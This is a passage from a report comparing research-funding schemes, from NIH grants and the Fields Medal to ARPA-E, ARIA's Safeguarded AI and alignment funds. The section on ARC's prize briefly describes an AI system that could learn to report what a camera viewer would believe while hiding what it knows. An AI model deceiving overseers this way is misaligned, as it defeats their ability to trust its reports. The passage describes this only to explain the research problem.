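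Losing does not seem to make people worse scientists, however. Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang made a similar comparison in 2019 among junior scientists who had applied for NIH grants. More of the narrow losers dropped out of the NIH system, but those who stayed later published more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. This may be partly because the weaker losers had left, but the researchers concluded that this could not explain the whole difference.

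The evidence from prizes is also mixed. The modest rise in citations that followed an HHMI appointment is a mild form of Merton's effect. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024), which draws on a large and varied set of prizes worldwide, found results that did not fit Merton's theory, including that prizewinners did not go on to work with more productive or more highly cited co-authors than other scientists did. The study compared collaborators and the innovativeness of research, and has little evidence on money, which is where the Dutch winners gained.

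NIGMS's own figures showed that few of its scientists keep two R01s for long, so winning one grant does not always lead to winning more. Across the NIH, 10.7% of investigators hold three or more project grants at once and 1.2% hold five or more, according to *FASEB Supports NIH Research Project Grant Cap with Key Safeguards* (Cobb, 2026). In 2026 the NIH asked for comments on limiting each investigator to two, three or four. The agency estimates that a cap would free between $1.3 billion and $3.5 billion for about 1,900 to 5,200 more investigators, or nearly $700,000 each (UCSF, *NIH Seeks Input on Proposed Cap for Research Project Grants per Investigator*). Such a cap would limit how much any one person can accumulate while still letting reviewers consider the applicant's record.

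A scientist with a university post usually keeps it when a grant lapses, but the people in the laboratory may lose their jobs. Wei Yang Tham and several colleagues linked university payroll records to tax and census data to study laboratories that depended on a single R01. When these laboratories went more than 30 days without money before the grant was renewed, their staff and students became about three percentage points more likely not to be working in the United States, an increase of 40%. About half of those people seem to have left the country for good, and they were far less likely to publish afterwards.

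The NIH did renew these laboratories' grants, but late. The harm therefore came from the interruption, not from a judgement that the work was poor, and a funder could have prevented it by deciding earlier or paying for a few more months. HHMI's two-year phase-out protects investigators who fail a review from a sudden loss of funding, and MIRA's promise to reduce budgets instead of ending them would protect most others.

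The NIH has recently created such gaps on a large scale. The government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and by the end of November the agency had committed about 5% as much grant money as by the same point in each of the previous two years. By the end of March 2026 it had made 54% fewer competitive awards than by the same date in 2024. It caught up by September, and in October NIH (2026) announced a record number of grants to early-career investigators. The annual totals therefore look almost normal, but many laboratories waited months for their money, and the AAMC reports that some institutions cut staff and admitted fewer graduate students.

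## MacArthur fellowships and the Fields Medal

Howard Hughes investigators eventually face a review panel, even if it is lenient, but a few awards involve no later review. The winner owes the funder nothing and cannot renew the award. In Manso's model, this arrangement helps because the funder cannot punish early failure, but hurts because the funder has no reward left to offer for late success. The MacArthur Fellowship is the best-known award of this kind, and the Fields Medal in mathematics provides some of the little quantitative evidence about theorists.

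### How the MacArthur Fellowship works

According to the MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows*, the foundation pays the $800,000 directly to the fellow, not to an institution, in equal quarterly instalments over five years. It asks for no reports or finished work and does not assess fellows' creativity during that time.

The MacArthur Foundation invites nominators, whose names it keeps secret, to propose people from any field. Staff collect opinions from experts, an independent committee chooses among the strongest candidates, and the foundation's board approves the list. The foundation received about 2,000 nominations a year in the early 2010s. The 2026 class had 20 members (Pollard, 2026, *The MacArthur Foundation's 'genius' fellows*).

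The MacArthur committee looks for exceptional creativity and a record that suggests more to come, and it considers whether the fellowship would make a difference to the person's work. In *Reflections and Results from Our Fellows Strategy Review*, the programme's director, Carruth, writes that the foundation favours people who would benefit from the money or visibility over those who are already well off or prominent. HHMI's jury in the 1990s did nearly the opposite, looking for nominees who already had NIH grants.

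The MacArthur Foundation raised the award from $500,000 to $625,000 in 2013, although most fellows in a survey had called the old amount sufficient. PBS's *Here are this year's 2022 MacArthur 'genius grant' recipients* (2022) reported the increase to the current $800,000, or $160,000 a year.

### What fellows did afterwards

The MacArthur Foundation surveyed 704 fellows for *MacArthur Fellows Program*, a review it carried out in 2012 and 2013, and received 300 replies. Of those who replied, 93% said the award had improved their financial stability and 88% said it had given them more opportunity to express their creativity. About three-quarters reported a positive effect on risk-taking in their work, while 8% said their personal or family time had suffered.

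Fellows can reliably report whether they felt freer, but they cannot know what they would have done without the award, and the grateful ones may have been more likely to reply. The review did not try to list what fellows had achieved since their awards. A second review, which the MacArthur Foundation finished in 2024, also focused on fellows' experiences and the programme's reputation. Fellows reported starting new projects, expanding old ones and acting on ideas they already had, though some described negative effects. The reviewers saw no need for major changes to the selection process.

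Some fellows did use the money to explore. Margie Profet had worked on reproductive biology for ten years when she won in 1993, and she used the award to change fields, according to Durso in *As MacArthur Fellowship Turns 15, Recipients Reflect On Its Impact*. However, *Crain's Chicago Business* found that 88% of the writers among the fellows had produced their greatest work before the award, and that they wrote fewer books afterwards, according to The Missouri Review (2005). But the foundation chooses writers who have already written something outstanding, and these were 48 years old on average when they won, so most would probably have written their best book by then anyway.

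*Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* gives the most careful outside evidence. Andrew Nepomuceno, Hilary Bayer and John Ioannidis studied 119 MacArthur fellows in scientific fields who won between 2004 and 2013. They compared each fellow's papers from the award year and the two years before it with those from the second to the fourth year after it, counting citations over equally long periods. The median fellow published one more paper after the award, a statistically significant increase, but the later papers received about three fewer citations each, and total citations barely changed.

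This study compares each fellow's work before and after the award, which leaves the award's effect unclear. If every good scientist has a one-in-ten chance of an exceptional three-year spell, and the committee picks people who have just had one, nine out of ten winners would do worse in the next three years even if the award had no effect. If the committee instead picks young people whose careers are taking off, their output would rise anyway, and the study would overstate the award's effect. The MacArthur committee probably picks some of each. The study also stops four years after the award, which may be too early to show a benefit, since the Howard Hughes investigators took four to five years to pull ahead.

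Strong nominees who did not win seem to be a suitable comparison group for MacArthur fellows, although the foundation's first review says that none exists. The committee reads files on such nominees every year and passes most of them over. The Pioneer Award evaluation used the same kind of group, finalists who did not win. Nepomuceno and his colleagues propose comparing winners with nominees, or even holding a lottery among equally deserving candidates. A MacArthur nominee never fully drops out of consideration, so some runners-up win later, but an evaluator could treat them as runners-up until the year they win. Only the foundation could do any of this, because the nominations are confidential.

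### Medallists and contenders

The Fields Medal is a retroactive prize: it rewards finished work. Unlike a prize for solving a set problem, it can reward any great achievement in mathematics. Every four years, two to four people aged 40 or younger receive it at the International Congress of Mathematicians. It comes with about $15,000 and more prestige than any other award in the subject. Its founder, John Charles Fields, wrote in 1932 that he also intended it as "an encouragement for further achievement". In *Prizes and Productivity* (2013), the economists Borjas and Doran tested whether it has that effect.

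Their test relies on the fact that great mathematicians often miss the medal for reasons unrelated to their work. Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won in 2002 if he had been born about three weeks later. According to Robert Langlands, Harish-Chandra missed the medal in 1958 because one committee member wrongly placed him in the same French school as another candidate and refused to honour two of its members.

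To find people like these, Borjas and Doran listed the winners of six other major mathematics prizes who had never won the medal. They kept the 43 whose work drew the most citations per year while they were eligible, and compared these "contenders" with 47 medallists. They split each contender's career at the last year he or she could have won. Up to that point, both groups published between three and four papers a year. Then the medallists slowed sharply, and a decade or two later they were publishing about 1.5 fewer papers a year than the contenders.

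The table shows how medallists changed after the award compared with contenders, after adjustment for age, calendar year and lasting differences between individuals.

| Outcome | Change for medallists relative to contenders |
|---|---|
| Papers per year, in years with at least one paper | About 24% fewer |
| Chance of publishing anything in a given year | 11.8 percentage points lower |
| Chance of a year in which citations per paper reach the top 0.5% in mathematics | 15.6 points lower |
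| Chance of writing papers that nobody cites | 5.3 points higher |
| Chance that a paper is in an unfamiliar field | 16 to 21 points higher |

The last row uses the American Mathematical Society's classification of papers into 73 fields. Borjas and Doran took the two fields in which each mathematician had published most while eligible for the medal, added the 15 fields closest to each, and counted everything else as unfamiliar. Before the medal year, about 5% of each group's papers were in unfamiliar fields. Afterwards the share rose to 10% for contenders and 25% for medallists.

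They then estimated how much of the slowdown came from these moves. The medal raised the chance that a paper was in an unfamiliar field by about 15 percentage points, or 0.6 more such papers a year for someone who writes four. Each takes about 0.2 years longer to produce. A medallist therefore loses 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years of working time every year, or 12%. This is half of the 24% fall in output.

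This rough calculation could be wrong in either direction. If medallists also slowed down for other reasons just as they began changing topics, the 0.2 years would include some of that slowdown, and the true share would be less than half. But in *Is There a Curse of the Fields Medal?*, Kollár (2015), a Princeton mathematician who sat on the 2014 medal committee, thinks the definition of an unfamiliar field is narrow enough to miss some real changes of direction.

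Kollár also objects to including two of the six prizes, the Abel and the Wolf, which usually go to people well over 40. Mathematicians who keep producing good work into old age are more likely to win them, so including these winners could make the contenders look unusually productive late in life. The objection is fair, but Borjas and Doran had already repeated the analysis without anyone who had won either prize, medallists included, and found similar results. In the end, Kollár thinks the decline may well be real and that medallists' broadening interests explain much of it.

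### Lost effort or exploration

A medal brings better job offers, invitations and a secure reputation, and economists expect people who become better off to take more leisure. On that reading, the other half of the decline is effort that mathematics lost. The drop in highly cited work and a small fall in the number of students medallists took on both fit this explanation. Kollár considers a more charitable one, that medallists hold back work they consider unworthy of a medallist. In that case they should have published fewer but better papers, yet their citations per paper also fell. He also mentions committees, directorships and public lectures, which take up time without being leisure.

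Yet the same security lets a mathematician take up a subject that looks beneath them. After winning the medal for work in topology, Stephen Smale began studying oscillators, such as pendulums and springs, which a physicist would consider elementary. This work helped lay the mathematical foundations of chaos theory. David Mumford left algebraic geometry for the mathematics of vision, and René Thom developed catastrophe theory. Borjas and Doran say these are the only well-known cases in their sample of a great pure mathematician later developing the mathematics of a distant applied subject, and all three men did so after winning the medal. Kollár answers with a contender, James Simons, who left academia and founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies.

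The data cannot show which of the two readings is correct because they record only papers and citations, and an exploratory move lowers both at first. The researchers did not read the papers or examine whether the moves proved worthwhile. The citation counts also cover only a limited set of journals, so they probably miss much of the influence that a mathematician has in biology or computer vision. A funder of pure mathematics and a funder of science in general could reasonably disagree about whether Smale's change of subject was a loss. A funder with a particular problem in mind runs the risk that a theorist who is free to explore will stop working on it.

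Still, the decline is hard to explain as exploration alone. In Manso's model, a researcher who explores gives up some early successes and more than makes up for them later, whereas the medallists were still behind after ten or twenty years. The Howard Hughes investigators changed topics less dramatically and wrote more top papers. They had money for staff and equipment, which a mathematician hardly needs, and they faced a renewal review. A Fields medallist had already won the highest honour in the subject by 40, and until the Abel Prize began in 2003, few prizes of comparable prestige were left to win. The medal was therefore close to a contract that tolerates failure but doesn't reward late success.

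### Other theorists with secure support

Tenure is a much more common form of unconditional support, and its effects differ by field. Professors in mathematics and business typically publish much less soon after getting tenure, while those in biology and medicine mostly keep up their pace, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?*. The drop does not depend on how many years a professor took to get tenure, so ageing is an unlikely explanation. Tripodi, one of the researchers, suggests in Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* that teams and continuing grants keep laboratories productive, whereas mathematicians work more on their own. Across all 15 disciplines, researchers published more of their highly cited papers before tenure and more of their most novel ones after it, much as Fields medalists moved to newer topics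 and were cited less after winning.

However, prizewinners in theoretical fields do not always slow down. Economists, like mathematicians, need little equipment, yet Ho Fai Chan and colleagues found that winners of the John Bates Clark Medal, the main prize for young American economists, went on to publish more and receive more citations than comparable economists. Borjas and Doran suspect that the economics committee can recognise a promising research programme before it produces results. If so, the Clark Medal result is partly a selection effect. A mathematics committee would find this harder, because nobody can tell in advance whether a proof will work.

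The impact of physics Nobel laureates' papers also falls temporarily after the prize. According to *Scientific elite revisited* (2020), it was about 18% lower in the second year, a larger dip than in chemistry or medicine. The number of papers did not fall significantly, and citation rates across the three sciences were back to their old level four years after the prize. Many of these physicists were experimenters, so the dip is only weak evidence about theorists.

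Borjas and Doran point out that mathematics has an advantage as a test case. In a laboratory science, a prize can also make research cheaper by attracting grants, which makes the effect of freedom hard to isolate. In mathematics, a prize mostly adds security and status. Freedom changed what these mathematicians worked on far more than anything in the Howard Hughes study, but it did not make them more productive in their own field.

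But medallists and tenured professors already had salaries and time to think before the award, so the medal brought them great prestige but little extra freedom. Five years of unconditional pay would give a theorist living on six-month grants the hours now spent teaching, consulting or writing the next application. None of these studies measured that gain. Some MacArthur Fellows have no post, but estimating the gain for them would require the list of nominees, which the foundation holds.

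## Milestone programmes and prizes

The MacArthur Foundation does not ask its fellows for plans or reports. In a milestone programme, a manager asks each team for both, checks progress every few months, and can rewrite the plan or end the project. A funder offering a prize makes no commitment to the researcher during the work, checks only the final result, and pays if it is good enough. Funders have used both milestone programmes and prizes for alignment research, including purely theoretical work.

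### How an ARPA programme runs

Milestone programmes are modelled on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Department of Defense created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency later became DARPA, and by the late 2010s it was spending about $3 billion a year through roughly 100 programme managers. ARPA-E, its counterpart in the Department of Energy, had about a tenth of that budget and 15 managers, called programme directors. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes what the two agencies have in common.

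A programme starts with a manager, whom the agency hires from a university, a company or elsewhere in government for three to five years. At ARPA-E, a new programme director may spend half of a three-year term looking for an important technical problem that nobody else is funding properly. The director visits researchers, holds workshops and defends the idea to colleagues. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that several former directors said the worst response to a pitch was for nobody to challenge it.

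The director then sets a target that a team can clearly hit or miss. In 2010 ARPA-E started a programme on storing electricity for the grid that would fund only ideas projected to cost $100 per kilowatt-hour, far below what storage cost at the time. A typical programme might divide $30 million among ten teams, some competing to solve the same problem in different ways.

DARPA managers can choose these teams without peer review. ARPA-E collects outside reviews, but its directors need not follow them. About half of its projects would not have been funded if the agency had chosen only the highest-scoring proposals. When two proposals had the same average score, directors were more likely to pick the one that reviewers disagreed about. Managers at both agencies also help assemble teams, for example by introducing an academic to a company.

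Before work begins, the team and the director agree on milestones, including "go/no-go" tests that decide whether the project continues. Every quarter the team reports its results and the director rates the project. Green means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. The director may lower, postpone or drop a milestone that turns out to be impossible, and may raise the next one if a milestone was too easy.

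The director can also add money or time, or suggest new partners. By law, ARPA-E directors must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. If ten teams are each due $1 million a year for three years, stopping two of them after the first year frees $4 million for the other teams or for a new idea.

In the 1960s and 1990s, DARPA's managers instead issued broad calls and backed promising people. The emphasis on go/no-go tests came mainly from two directors, George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether between 2001 and 2008. Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers halved. The computer network that grew into the internet, DARPA's most famous success, dates from the 1960s, so it is weak evidence for strict milestones. Because DARPA's methods have changed over time, a theorist interested in AI Forge, its joint programme with the National Science Foundation,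 would learn more from the programme's contract terms than from DARPA's reputation.

### What ARPA-E's directors did with their powers

Most of the quantitative evidence concerns ARPA-E, because DARPA has rarely let outsiders see its records. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed ARPA-E's internal data for the National Academies' review. The table shows how a project's rating changed from one quarter to the next.

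| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of ARPA-E projects rated red had improved by the next quarter. That figure is probably a little too high, because it excludes projects that ended before their next rating. Even so, stopping every project at its first red rating would have ended many that later recovered. ARPA-E had no such rule, and some projects ran to full term despite several red quarters in a row.

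About four in ten projects were rated red in at least one quarter, but ARPA-E's directors ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early. At the average award of $2.3 million, the 440 projects cost about $1 billion. If the 25 stopped halfway through on average, the agency saved about $29 million, or 3%. But budgets grew by an average of $200,000 per project, or about $88 million in all, and the average project was extended by half a year.

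The directors mostly renegotiated milestones. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with renegotiated milestones is probably higher because the database did not record changes to existing ones. In *Building a Culture of Risk Taking*, Gerbi (2023) writes from her experience of running ARPA-E that many projects in such programmes will miss their extremely ambitious milestones. In practice, then, the agency tolerated early failure more than its rules suggest.

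Even if directors seldom stop projects, the possibility might lead a researcher to play safe, as the subjects under threat did in the lemonade experiment. But those subjects chose their own strategies in private, like the researcher in Manso's model. An ARPA director chooses the untested method, writes it into the contract and checks every quarter that the team is using it. Azoulay and his co-authors therefore say that exploration in the ARPA model happens mainly at the level of the director, who needs a tolerance for failure that the team's contract does not provide.

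Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that ARPA-E staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had shortened or reduced were less likely to produce early results, such as papers and patents, than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management reduces the risk of a portfolio of uncertain projects. But because the cuts were not random, the data cannot show how much of the difference arose because staff spotted weak projects and how much because losing money halfway through disrupted the teams' work.

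It is unclear how much the individual director matters once a project is running. Directors serve short terms, so 70% of projects changed director at least once. These projects were no more likely than the others to be stopped or to end on a red rating, and they were somewhat more likely to file a patent application. Either the milestones and support staff kept projects on course without the person who had designed the programme, or the agency's ratings were too crude to show the effect of losing that person.

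ARPA-E's results are respectable but not spectacular. Its awards led to more patents than similar Department of Energy awards and at least as many publications. *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (Physics Today, 2020) reports on a comparison of 25 start-ups from the agency's first group of awards with other clean-energy start-ups. The ARPA-E companies patented at twice the rate of the others but did no better commercially. The sample was small, and the agency's defenders reply that its job is to develop technology, not to sell it.

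A single very large success could justify an agency's whole budget, as the internet arguably did for DARPA, but a decade of data on a small agency is unlikely to include one. The National Academies' committee could not tell whether the projects that directors chose against the reviewers' scores did better or worse, because too few had finished.

### What a manager adds, and where

The best argument for the model is that a programme director can coordinate research. Ten scientists with separate R01s have little reason to work on parts that fit together, whereas a director can fund the missing part and introduce people who need each other's results. One study of MIT researchers found that those funded by DARPA were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies. A shared target can also be useful outside the programme. ARPA-E's 2010 target of $100 per kilowatt-hour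 became the benchmark for the whole storage industry.

A target also makes it easier to hold the funder to account. Anyone can check whether a battery costs $100 per kilowatt-hour, but it is hard to tell whether a researcher with a free choice of topic chose well. A director with discretion can also back an idea that reviewers dislike because it is new. These advantages depend on one another, and Azoulay and his co-authors argue that a funder who copies only part of the model, such as letting staff choose projects without managing them closely afterwards, may do worse than one who adopts all of it.

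They also say the model needs a goal with measurable sub-goals. They doubt it would suit the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists understand. They consider basic research a poor fit for the same reason.

Progress on the stop-button problem has no measure like a falling price. If a theorist saw why the 100-point award fails, a director who only checked the plan would rate that quarter yellow, while one who understood the problem might suggest what to try next. ARPA-E's technical staff try to work out what a team has learned from a missed milestone instead of just recording the miss. Milestone funding for theory would depend on finding a director who can do this.

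### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows the ARPA model, and its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest in this comparison to apply that model to mathematical approaches to AI safety. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, designed the programme and became its first director. In his design, people would write a mathematical model of something an AI might control, such as a power grid, and state precisely what must not go wrong. An advanced AI would then propose a controller together with a proof that it meets those conditions, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

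Under the original plan, mathematicians and programmers would build the tools for writing models and proofs, a new non-profit would receive £18 million to train AI systems to use them, and other teams would apply the results in industry. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the £18 million award, shows in unusual detail how theory can fit into a milestone programme. The theorists had to deliver a full specification of the language for models and proofs by September 2026, so that the programmers could finish the software about a year later. Applicants for the £18 million also had to propose their own technical milestones, though ARIA encouraged them to list many research directions and expected them to drop most.

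The theorists could accept a deadline because other people needed something definite from them, whereas no other team is waiting for a result on the stop-button problem. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, describes the product as a reference definition of the languages, with rules for combining models and a library of results about when those combinations work. The mathematics is ambitious, since one framework has to cover discrete and continuous systems, chance, and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. Still, a reader can tell whether a specification exists and whether a programmer can build from it.

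ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in autumn 2025, around the time applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop would soon appear without it, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to colleagues, the agency's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop at once, which Dalrymple had not realised he could do. The chief executive agreed to the cancellation during a call soon afterwards.

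The money went to the tools, including the theory. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in areas such as energy and transport and turned to cybersecurity, where it thought proofs of correctness were needed soonest. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, existing application projects would run to their scheduled end, the tool-building teams' contracts would not change, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, would replace Dalrymple as director. By December 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles.

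ARIA moved £18 million after a few conversations, which a peer-review panel could hardly do, and its reason was sound if Dalrymple was right about AI progress. It also kept its promises to the teams it had already funded, which matters for its reputation. Much of the burden fell on applicants. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and anyone else could apply, but without that funding. Each application was 30 to 50 pages long and needed evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million.

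The cancellation also left a gap in the plan. Under the 2025 timetable, the new organisation would have approved the programmers' requirements and taken over the software in 2027. Ammann now says ARIA is still working out who will maintain the tools after the programme ends.

The change of purpose matters more to a funder of alignment theory. The programme first aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a mathematical gatekeeper. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with secure software. That may be a better use of the money, but the director made the choice. A theorist who had joined because of the gatekeeper idea could not take the grant elsewhere, whereas a Howard Hughes investigator could have continued the original work.

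### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. The project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million for work on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and on how to design systems that do not attempt them. AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work.

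Applicants to UK AISI's Alignment Project had to describe the problem in up to 500 words and the expected deliverables and timeline in up to another 500. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required every proposal to pass five criteria. It had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and come from a team likely to deliver. "Feasible" meant clearly defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, and "actionable" meant clear, tangible outputs. Shortlisted applicants then spent about a month improving their proposals with an AISI researcher, who had no vote in the final decision.

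The payment terms are stricter than those of most research grants. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI pays monthly in arrears, after receiving reports on milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. If a researcher cannot complete the project, AISI may, after a formal review, end the funding or reclaim part of it unless there are valid reasons. If the researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. At the end of the project, AISI checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. By Azoulay and Li's definition, these awards are closer to contracts than to grants.

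AISI's conditions are less restrictive for a theorist than they first appear, because it accepts research papers as deliverables. A theorist can promise a paper on decision rules for systems with a stop button without promising to find the right rule, and a proof that no rule works would make a good paper. A dead end should count as a valid reason for not finishing, though this is decided at review. The researcher also talks regularly with an expert, typically in a monthly call. But a project must normally finish within two years, and a theorist who applies saying "I would like to think about this and see" would fail the feasibility test.

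More than 800 people or teams applied in the first round. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. New partners, including OpenAI, had by then raised the total to £27 million, about £450,000 per project. One theory grant went to economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues. They are adapting the economics of incentives and information to AI, and one of their topics is how designers could influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

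The payment rules suit researchers like Bergemann and Morris, who hold named professorships, because a university can pay salaries while it waits for a monthly reimbursement. Independent researchers could apply, but AISI said it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money. That organisation would have to cover the costs until it was reimbursed or make the researchers wait for their money.

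UK AISI initially planned to open a second round in summer 2026. *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher whose project ends in 2027 therefore cannot count on a successor scheme, however good the results.

### Payment without a plan

Prizes require no proposals, milestones or reports. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, offered one of the best-known prizes in the field, for work on eliciting latent knowledge. This means getting an AI system to report what it has worked out internally. ARC's example is a system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the footage looks the same as if the diamond were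 safe. The system may represent the difference internally, but if people train it by checking its answers against the footage, it can score well by saying whatever a viewer would believe.

ARC had already published a list of training methods and, for each, a counterexample in which the system would still give wrong answers. To win at least $5,000, an entrant had to propose a method that handled every known counterexample. More promising ideas could win up to $50,000. This was a clever way to avoid the difficulty of setting milestones for theory. ARC could define progress as overcoming the objections its own researchers knew, without saying what a solution would look like or asking anyone to schedule one.

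ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The other 141 proposals earned nothing. Nobody won $50,000, and the problem remained unsolved. The contest quickly drew many people to an obscure question, and ARC did not have to predict which of them would have good ideas. But the contest needed judges who could find the flaw in a new proposal, and it got about two months of attention, mostly as short proposals rather than sustained research.

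The Corrigibility Research Fund, run by a single manager, offers both grants and prizes for research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Its first round of grants, with a deadline in August 2026, received more than 100 applications for a total of about $2.5 million, but the fund could afford at most $150,000. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* announces eight grants totalling $132,000, an average of $16,500.

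The manager describes the method in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*. Requests ranged from $1,000 to $300,000. After reading every application, the manager judged about 75% not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising. As a check, a separate AI agent then assessed each one against written instructions. The manager thinks merely adequate applications should usually get nothing, because most of the benefit comes from a few outstanding successes. Many applicants who seemed worth funding also received nothing, and the manager referred many of them to Lightcone Commons, a platform where other funders can see their applications.

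Unlike ARC's prizes, these are retroactive and have no set question. They cover excellent research on corrigibility from any time in 2026. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), the plan was to award $40,000 at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December. Nobody has to apply, so the manager has to notice the work. In the comments on the announcement, the manager told a critic who considered the whole field harmful that some of the prize money had already been set aside for another critic of corrigibility. The second critic would have had trouble writing a proposal for a milestone programme with corrigibility as its goal.

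A retroactive prize can encourage later work if researchers believe the fund will keep paying, which a new fund with a small budget has yet to establish. It cannot cause work that was finished before the researcher heard of it. For the winner's next work, the prize is much like a small MacArthur fellowship for someone who has just done something good.

### Who bears the risk

A grant pays for the work whether or not the idea succeeds, while a prize requires the researcher to fund the attempt and recover the money only if she wins. Suppose a theorist needs $5,000 a month to live on and has an idea that would take six months to explore, with a one-in-four chance of a prize-winning result. A funder who gives $30,000 grants to people like her spends an average of $120,000 per success. A $120,000 prize costs the funder the same and, on average, covers her costs.

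She would be unwise to accept it. Suppose she has $60,000 in savings, could otherwise take a job that covers her living costs, and would be as upset by losing half her savings as she would be pleased by doubling them. She has a three in four chance of failing, which would halve her savings to $30,000. To make up for that risk, success would have to double her savings three times, to $480,000. Since she would still have $30,000 after the six months, the prize would have to be $450,000. Someone with $300,000 in savings would do the same work for a prize of about $142,000, and someone with $20,000 could not do it for any prize, because the money would run out after four months.

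A prize large enough to attract the theorist with $60,000 would cost the funder nearly four times as much per success as grants. The extra money compensates the theorist for the role of luck, as in Holmström's model, and people with less money need more compensation. Real prizes are much smaller, and few people would give up a salary for a chance at one. ARC's maximum prize was $50,000, and the Corrigibility Research Fund planned to divide about $100,000 among all its winners in 2026.

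Prizes are much more attractive to a professor, a company researcher or a student with a stipend who works on the problem in spare hours. Their salary or stipend already covers their living costs, so they lose only time if they fail, and even $5,000 may be worth trying for. In terms of Manso's model, their regular income provides the tolerance for early failure and the prize adds the reward for late success. Prizes are therefore a cheap way to draw some attention from people with secure positions, but they provide poor support for everyone else, even though anyone can win one without credentials or a host institution.

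Payment in arrears creates a milder form of the same problem. AISI's grantees face little risk of not being paid, but someone still has to cover the first month's wages. A prize also adds uncertainty about how the work will be judged. ARC's entrants could test their ideas against the published counterexamples before submitting them, whereas a researcher hoping for a retroactive prize has to guess what the manager will consider excellent several months later.

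A grant for living expenses combined with the chance of a prize comes close to the contract that Manso recommends. The Corrigibility Research Fund offers both, but its average grant would support the theorist in this example for little more than three months. About 25 applicants seemed promising or better on a first reading, and eight received grants. The others could still compete for the prizes at their own expense.

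## Small grants to independent AI safety researchers

The theorist with $60,000 in savings should not work for a prize, but from 2017 she could ask the Long-Term Future Fund for a few months' salary instead. The fund belonged to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. It closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each, according to EA Funds, the charity's grantmaking programme. Its remit was the long-term future of humanity, but in practice it came to focus mostly on risks from AI. It funded independent researchers as well as students, conference organisers, biosecurity specialists and small organisations.

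### From application to renewal

The application form was always open, took less than an hour to complete and accepted requests between $1,000 and $500,000, according to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*. Applicants had to show they had the skills for the work but did not need a degree or an institutional affiliation.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. The fund explained in 2023 that managers mostly scored how likely an application was to deserve funding, without estimating its benefit per dollar. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants averaging $34,600.

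When managers disagreed, they leaned towards funding an application that one of them loved and the others felt neutral about. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) defend this in *May 2023 to March 2024*, arguing that one person's enthusiasm is more likely to pick out a great success than everybody's mild approval. ARPA-E's directors also liked proposals that split their reviewers. The managers sometimes backed a person despite their own view of the project. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that Oliver Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's work on alignment. Turner's research directions did not excite Habryka, but Turner kept finding more in them than Habryka had expected.

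Managers usually offered about 70% of what they thought the applicant could earn in industry. They wanted to keep good people from leaving for companies without attracting those who hoped for easy money and little supervision. Someone who could earn $150,000 would get $105,000 a year, or $52,500 for six months. Habryka estimated that self-employed people need 20% to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Unless the manager added money for these costs, the $105,000 was worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500. Six-month stipends for alignment work ranged from $6,000 for a man who planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires to $90,000 for someone with a strong record.

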